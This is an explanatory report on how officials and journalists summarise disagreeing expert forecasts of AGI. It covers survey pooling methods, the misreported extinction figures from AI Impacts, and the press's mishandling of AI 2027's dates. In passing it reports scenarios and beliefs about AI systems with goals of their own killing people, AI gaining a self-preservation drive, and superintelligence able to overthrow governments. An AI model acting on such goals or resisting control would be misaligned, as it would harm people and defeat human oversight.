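# How governments and journalists summarise expert forecasts that disagree widely

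## Why forecasts of the same event differ by decades, and how they can be summarised

Experts who forecast the same event often disagree, sometimes so widely that no single date or number can represent their views as a group. Governments still have to plan with these forecasts, and journalists still have to report them. The problem is familiar in earthquake engineering, epidemiology and climate science. It is now acute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and many experts think there is some chance it will not arrive before 2100.

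Some of the most carefully specified figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. In its survey of April and May 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panel members estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this agreement if it happened.

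The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI arriving by the study's cutoff date. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, also said 80% and put the date at 2047. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers also gave 2047, for machines that beat people at every task. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI more competent than any human expert, in 2027.

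### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the gap arises because forecasters have different events in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, list eight families of definition for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". Other definitions require the mental versatility of a well-educated adult, the ability to automate AI research, or an effect on society as large as the Industrial Revolution's. A system could meet OpenAI's definition long before it had an effect that large. Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, requires concrete, checkable tests, which are easier to meet than many definitions; its median forecast was about 2033 in early 2026. Some forecasts come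 with no definition. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, asks how anyone will score that prediction a year later.

Forecasters also mix up three stages that Sarma and colleagues separate. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then people use it widely, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists the economic change, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right. After American factories began to electrify, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads much faster, and nobody knows whether AI will have a similar lag.

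Forecasts change with the wording of the question, even when the event seems to be the same. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked the rest when labour would be fully automated. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, yet the median for the second question was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues add that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. LEAP's own question has a small ambiguity of this kind. The main text of the Institute's post sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote sets it at "the top human performance", and AI would probably not reach both in the same year.

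Much disagreement remains even after differences in definition and wording are removed. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This is an observation in a literature review, not a measurement. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the closest thing to a direct test, points the same way. Superforecasters and domain experts spent months exchanging arguments and still differed substantially about the dangers of AI at the end.

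Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how to interpret the evidence. One dispute is over whether scaling, which means putting more computing power and data through today's kind of model, is enough to reach AGI. Those who think it is expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think deep learning needs new ideas expect it in the mid-2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical among them in the 2050s or later. A separate dispute is over how fast the economy would absorb such systems. AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, which sceptics take as a sign of slow uptake. Their opponents reply that electricity also took decades to show in the statistics, and that nobody can tell from today's figures how quickly far more capable systems would spread. The lack of a large effect is consistent with both views, so it will not settle the dispute for some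 time.

Two commentators on the progress of 2026 differ similarly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After seeing AI advance in fields where answers can be checked, he considered what that implied for AI research itself, and by November he expected superintelligence by 2030. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given in July, held that AI is still best understood as a normal technology and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Their main disagreement is about how soon AI might improve itself, not the four months between their forecasts. Narayanan allows that self-improving AI could break the pattern of normal technology, and Patel thinks this is about to happen.

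In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out which beliefs go together. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. The survey defined AGI for all of them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can always switch off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive towards self-preservation.

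The groups also disagreed about whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, the technical question that matters most for forecast dates. Only 27% of the sample agreed that they can. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Field then gave each respondent one of four short readings, ranging from an argument for taking the danger seriously to a magazine article that never mentions AGI, and opinions barely changed.

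Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research, but the evidence for this is thin. Knowing one standard concept in the field had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The survey included about ten safety researchers at most, and most came from the fellowship that funded the work. Field also asked when people *should* build AGI, not when they will. The survey therefore shows which beliefs tend to occur together, but it cannot explain why one expert forecasts AGI in 2030 and another in 2060.

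Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, but the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did, and much more than the general public did. In the 2026 survey, the panel forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Company leaders know their unreleased systems best, but the firms with the boldest forecasts are often also the ones investing most, so their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts.

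### What a single date leaves out

A careful forecaster holds a forecast distribution, meaning probabilities spread over all the possible dates, rather than a single date. Surveys usually collect only a few points of this distribution. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes surveys in which AI researchers gave three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. Analysts then fitted a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combined the results, making judgement calls at both steps.

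To get one date out of a distribution, someone has to choose a point on it. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date with half the probability before it. The mean is the probability-weighted average date. All of them coincide if the distribution is symmetrical with a single peak, but forecasts of AGI tend to be lopsided, since AGI cannot arrive in the past and may arrive very late. Take an invented forecaster who, in December 2026, thinks only five dates possible:

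| Date | Probability | Total probability by then | Years after 2028, times probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 2032 | 15% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 2036 | 15% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 2045 | 20% | 80% | 3.4 |
| 2080 | 20% | 100% | 10.4 |

The mode is 2028. The running total passes 50% at 2036, so the median is 2036. The last column adds up to 15.6 years, so the mean is 2028 plus 15.6, or about 2044. Three newspapers could report this one forecaster's date as 2028, 2036 and 2044 without any of them making an arithmetical mistake. The mean is also sensitive to the last date. Moving that date from 2080 to 2180 raises the mean by 20 years but does not change the mode or median. If the last 20% stands for "never", the forecast has no mean.

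Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Multiplying LEAP's conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that it does gives a 20% probability by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough, because the medians of separate questions need not come from the same expert. The span from 2039 to 2065 describes the uncertainty within a typical expert's own forecast, not how far apart the experts are.

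Comparing dates can make a disagreement look larger than it is. Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, thirteen years after Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence. Yet both also estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50% and Erdil about 20%, and they agreed that the difference was not huge. A date can also be reported without its probability. The researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The interview, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, is titled "We could be 12 months away", which replaces the one-in-three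 chance with "could".

Forecasters' track records cannot settle which forecast of AGI to trust. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if the forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and the first arrival of AGI will supply only one. Metaculus has a good record on shorter-term questions, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, that does not guarantee accuracy about something unprecedented.

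Near-term AI forecasts offer a partial check on longer-range ones, and most forecasters have expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. For example, LEAP's experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. AI also went on to solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October, after the panel had given its AGI dates. These results are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, but it is harder to infer by how much, because a forecaster can miss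 a benchmark by a year or two without being decades wrong about AGI.

### Five ways to handle the spread

An official or an editor who faces such a spread can do one of five things, or some mixture of them.

- Selection means presenting one forecast, or one end of the range, as if it stood for expert opinion, and it risks hiding from the audience that other experts disagree.
- With range reporting, the official or editor states the spread without combining the forecasts, which can leave out how many experts stand where and how likely they think each part of the range.
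- Pooling combines the forecasts into one by a stated rule, such as a mean or a median; if half a panel says 2030 and half says 2070, the pooled date is 2050, which no member believes, and the split itself has disappeared.
- Someone can instead write scenarios, internally consistent accounts of several possible futures, but these often carry no probabilities, and readers may then be unable to tell the likely from the merely possible.
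- Finally, a government can look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures though it may be best in none, at the risk of dropping whatever the experts do know about which futures are more likely.

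## A survey of AI researchers and the headlines it produced

The 2047 date for machines that beat people at every task comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In October 2023, AI Impacts and its academic partners emailed every author they could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those they reached. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reduced the answers to a handful of dates and percentages in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had posted a first version in January 2024, and the headlines followed the same month.

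The 2023 forecasts are now a historical record. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI's mathematical results of 2026 have overtaken that forecast. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. It promised the results "soon" in its *FAQ* of October 2025 but had not posted them on its blog by mid-April 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result concerns policy, so it does not replace the dates and probabilities of 2023.

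### From three answers to one date

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the probability of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that machines would beat people at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a probability curve that rises towards 100% over time.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, which start at zero and have a long tail of late dates. Two numbers fix its shape, so the curve usually passes near the three points and not exactly through them. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first person's curve gives to the milestone arriving within t years, and so on up to the nth person, the combined curve is

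F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Averaging probabilities with equal weights in this way is the simplest linear pool, one of several pooling rules. Three invented respondents show what it does:

| Respondent | Probability by 2033 | By 2043 | By 2053 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| C | 2% | 5% | 10% |
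| Average | 24% | 45% | 60% |

The average of the three forecasts passes 50% in about 2046. A's median is 2033, B's is 2043 and C's is long after 2053, so the pooled date does not show how widely they disagree.

Averaging probabilities does handle answers of "never" well. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. If they had averaged dates, a single such answer among the 1,714 used for this question would have made the result more than 58,000 years later. In an average of probabilities, that answer adds roughly zero at every date, which lowers the combined curve only slightly.

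The paper's chart of the result shows a random sample of the individual curves, which differ widely, and a narrow band around the combined curve. The band is a confidence interval for the average. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied, and the researchers warn that opinions had not converged. A journalist who mistook the band for the range of expert opinion would badly understate the disagreement.

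### How the wording moved the date

The combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. In the previous survey, in 2022, the 50% date for beating people at every task was 2060.

Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both questions covered only what would be feasible. Grace and colleagues point to two other differences. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about labour came after questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and after respondents had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases first may have led them to give later dates. The researchers do not know whether it did, but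 the gap is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, because it has exceeded sixty years in all three published surveys.

The answers also depended on the format of the question. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point in 2040, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it in 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year fall in the estimate since 2022, but it did not cause that fall, because AI Impacts used both formats in both surveys.

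AI Impacts presented both results and wrote in its announcement that the two questions "got very different answers" and that individuals disagreed a lot. Headline writers chose the earlier date. VentureBeat led with a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. When the journal version appeared in 2025, PYMNTS ran *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, which described the survey as released "this month", though the answers were two years old. The headline also omits the 50% probability, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the experts thought 2047 likely or barely possible. An editor could have drawn the headline "AI will not be able to take every job until 2116" from the same paper.

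### Four questions about extinction

Nearly every respondent answered two questions that mentioned human extinction. In the first, they had to assume that machines would at some point beat people at every task, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three wordings, all of which asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

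| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

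The median answer was 10% on the question about losing control of AI but 5% on the general question, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. This happened because different people answered each question and people like round numbers. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median was 5%. On the question about control, 51% did, so the median was 10%. The difference of four percentage points is small enough to be chance. The same two questions also produced medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* offered much the same explanation.

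The means are higher than most of the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. For the extremely bad outcome, the mean was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% for the version limited to a century. So "researchers' average estimate of the risk" could be 5%, 9%, 10%, 14% or 16%, depending on the question and the kind of average.

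Medians can also hide a change of opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but many of them still gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%.

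### "Half of AI researchers"

The most repeated claim about extinction comes from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Of these, 162 answered the question about losing control of AI, and half of them (81) gave a probability of at least 10%.

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in the New York Times opinion article *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash. They then reported that "over 700 top academics and researchers" at the leading AI companies had taken part in a survey, and that half gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. They correctly presented 10% as a minimum and included disempowerment. But this was half of 162 people, not of 700, and AI Impacts had chosen respondents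 for their conference papers, not for any role in building a company's models. The article also attributed the danger to "future A.I. systems" in general, but the 2022 median on the general question was 5%.

Other versions left out more detail. In talks recorded in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, Harris kept the inability to control AI but left out disempowerment, so the whole probability seemed to be for extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark left out both in an article for TIME. BroBible's own headline dropped the 10% as well. The headline is almost certainly true, since anyone who gives extinction a small chance believes that AI "could" cause it, but readers may well take it to mean that half the field expects extinction.

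In a 2023 fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin traced the claim to its source and objected that the question had a response rate of 4%. That figure is 162 divided by the 4,271 people contacted, so it counts everyone who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. AI Impacts had assigned the question at random, so the relevant response rate is the survey's 17%. With only 162 answers, however, the 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if the respondents represented the field perfectly. Dropout is another reason for caution, because only 73% of the people who began the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and the direct extinction questions came towards the end.

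Sundin's objection to the choice of question is stronger, since campaigners used the one with the higher median. Even so, "about half" was a reasonable description of the 2022 answers. Of the 559 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 48% gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this figure and quotes the wording of the outcome. It is the most careful of these versions, though it gives the number of people as 738. After January 2024, anyone who still wrote "half" was relying on an old survey or on the one question in the new survey for which it remained true.

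### "A 5% chance"

The 2023 results led to a new set of headlines, all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in Scientific American that January. The median answer was 5%, meaning that half of respondents gave 5% or more and half gave 5% or less. Scientific American correctly reported that half of respondents predicted "5 percent or more", but most other outlets changed the finding in some way.

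Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as a view the researchers shared. Its opening sentence gave 5% as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the median for the question about control was 10%. IT Brew called the 5% an "average estimate", which most readers will take to be the mean, but the mean for the general extinction question was three times as high. Felton's (2024) headline, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, was vaguer but more accurate, because it did not attribute one probability to all the researchers.

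Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. But 58% of respondents had given *at least* 5%, and some had given far more. Semafor then wrote that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". This counts only respondents who gave at least 5% as agreeing, though someone who gave 3% also thinks that AI could do so. The survey also found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise it.

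The 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave, but it is also easy to misread as a share of people and to report that about 5% of researchers see a high chance of extinction. If all 1,321 people who answered the general question had written "5%", the median would be 5% and none of them would see a high chance. If 51% had written "5%" and the rest "90%", the median would still be 5%, but nearly half would expect disaster. To count the people who see a high chance, a journalist has to choose a threshold and look up how many respondents reached it. According to Sundin, 50 of 559 respondents in 2022, or 9%, put the extremely bad outcome at 50% or more.

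Nearly all the headlines also left out disempowerment and mentioned only extinction, which is shorter but brings different causes to mind. AI Impacts had deliberately widened the question to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if people survived. It concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some of them wrote about other disasters in their comments.

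Some coverage quotes well-known individuals instead of citing surveys. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the odds estimated by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (over 10% within a decade), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk (as high as 20%). Readers know whose view each figure is, but all of the figures are at 10% or above, while 53% of the researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave odds below 10%.

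### The critics and the reply

Some researchers faulted the survey as well as the reporting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that some of them required people to assume that machines would eventually beat humans at every task, and that almost any answer could then support alarm. His objection applies to the question about long-run outcomes, but the three direct extinction questions contain no such assumption. The people who answered those three were somewhat more likely to give a probability of 10% or more, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the results.

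Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction. AI Impacts largely accepts that the numbers are rough, and sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". It argues in defence that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey is good evidence against that claim. It shows what researchers believe, which is useful even if their probabilities are poor.

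Other objections concerned who replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that junior people would be more likely to answer. She was right about seniority, as authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But this made little difference to the result, because 59% of those who replied gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents. There is no such check for ethics researchers, whom AI Impacts did not invite as a group.

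Critics also noted that AI Impacts receives money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy that promote effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. People who share that worry might have been keener to reply. AI Impacts answers that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It argues more convincingly that committed campaigners cannot have produced the median of 5%, because respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of such machines had the same median. The argument is weaker for the mean, since a few very high answers can raise it without moving the median.

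Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who had come to a talk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% when asked a close variant of the general question before the event.

People may also use "5%" loosely, for any small chance. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The tournament's organisers also questioned members of the public, whose answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were shown examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, before answering. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that nobody has yet replicated the finding. Both points are fair, but AI Impacts has not tested whether such examples would lower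 its own respondents' answers.

### Why the 3% and the 5% answer different questions

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London make the most developed criticism in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities of catastrophe hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks might be. This is partly unfair, because Grace and colleagues also asked about eleven other causes for concern. The most widespread concern was false information, such as deepfakes, which 86% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Newspapers paid far less attention to that result.

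O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. Although the team is British, only 11% of respondents who named a country worked in the United Kingdom. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the replies it analysed came from 4% of the people invited. Because this share was so low and the team offered no payment, its sample is at least as open to self-selection as the one it criticises.

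The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%. The team concluded that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks, despite the attention these receive in the media and in policy.

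The 3% is the share of people who named extinction as their greatest worry, while the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so neither can be worked out from the other. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening or because she can do something about it. Another may give extinction a 1% chance and worry about it more than anything else, because the loss would be total.

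Small percentages are also normal for a question of this kind. Each person could name only one thing, the answers fell into about fifty categories, and no category exceeded 11%. Only 7% of AI researchers named jobs, but few people would conclude that the other 93% are unconcerned about unemployment. O'Donovan and colleagues also separated concerns that AI Impacts had combined, counting "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) apart from existential risk. Adding these to existential risk brings the share to at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into more than one category.

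The London team also takes its results as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology and not a potential superintelligence. The 3% is weak evidence for this, and another of the team's results is evidence against it, since 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5% of them did. The AI Impacts figures are compatible with most people who expect AGI worrying more about something else.

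## How newspapers reported the dates in AI 2027

Several newspapers misreported when AI 2027's five authors expected AGI, even though journalists had far fewer forecasts to summarise than in the AI Impacts survey, which had thousands of answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It describes in detail how AI might develop from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence around the end of 2027.

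In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its programming in early 2027. China steals its best model, AI starts to speed up its own improvement, and superintelligence follows within about a year. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months and humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, but also called the story "one of many possible futures".

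AI 2027 includes many details that its writers thought unlikely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would adopt the particular goals it has in the story. He also explained why they could not just write down the most likely event at each step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the most likely outcome for each month is that nothing drastic happens, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

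The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander, who wrote the post, explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, his single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The other authors' medians were later.

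| Author | Milestone | Mode in April 2025 | Median in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | AI that fully automates coding | 2027 or close to it | 2030 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2027 or close to it | 2031 |
| Alexander and other team members | Intelligence explosion | 2027 or close to it | Late 2020s or early 2030s |

AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The modes other than Kokotajlo's are approximate, because they are based on Lifland's recollection that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

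### "Delayed" to 2034

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's research group released a new forecasting model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Visitors to its website could change the assumptions and see how the dates moved. The Guardian reported the new dates in January under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which opens by saying that the expert "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

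The Independent followed with *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Its standfirst said that a model predicting superintelligence "has been delayed", though the model was new and only its predicted dates were later. The Washington Post's headline was "The world has a few more years", as quoted in a copy of the authors' reply on the Longterm Wiki. In the trade press, TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

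Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", but Kokotajlo had made no such prediction. In the AI 2027 ending where people die, they die in 2030. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", although the authors had declined to claim they knew.

### What the authors corrected

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead replied on 27 January 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They objected first that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied they were once confident of 2027, when they had never been confident of any year.

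Their second complaint was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode, 2027, with a date from the new model. The median of an AGI forecast usually falls after the mode, so this comparison would make a forecaster whose opinion had not changed seem to have moved their date for AGI later. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted himself, though in that case both dates were his.

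The date on the website came from running the model once with every assumption set to its median value, so it was not strictly a median either. The result of such a run can differ considerably from the median of many runs in which the assumptions vary. Suppose development has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years, independently of the other. Each stage has a median of two years, so a single run with median values takes four. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations take four years or less, and the median total is seven.

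The third error was that the same four newspapers presented the website's default results, which used Lifland's assumptions, as Kokotajlo's. Lifland had expected AGI about three years later than Kokotajlo even in April 2025, so this mistake added years to the apparent delay.

The correction records past forecasts, so readers can work out how far each man had really moved his forecast. When the authors have only a year for a forecast, they treat it as the middle of that year.

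| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| The comparison in the press | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

By the same convention, about one of the seven years came from starting at Kokotajlo's mode instead of his median, and about two and a half came from a real change in his forecast. The other three and a half came from ending with a different forecast. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI, and was almost certainly the date the website displayed with Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's mode moved less than his median. Lifland told AXRP that the mode was now around 2028 or 2029, and that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

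The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later but got the size of the change badly wrong. Lifland slightly understates his own change. He told the podcast that he had moved his forecasts back by "one to three years or something like that", which is less than the recorded change in his AGI forecast. Some of that change had little to do with how fast AI was advancing. In July 2025 he moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the original model, in which outside critics had found problems.

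Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts would have helped readers more than either number. His median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020. It was 2027 by the end of 2022 and stayed there until early 2025. The median had fallen by more than forty years before he pushed it back by less than four, but most readers learned only the phrase "delays timeline" about his record.

### How much of this was the journalists' fault

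Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the mistake about modes and medians was "tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or new modes very prominently. The year was in the title, while the medians were in a launch post and supplementary material. They added a note to the scenario only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. That was before the January articles, but by then readers already associated the scenario with 2027. Lifland thinks the name contributed to readers' focus on the date, which was stronger than the team had anticipated.

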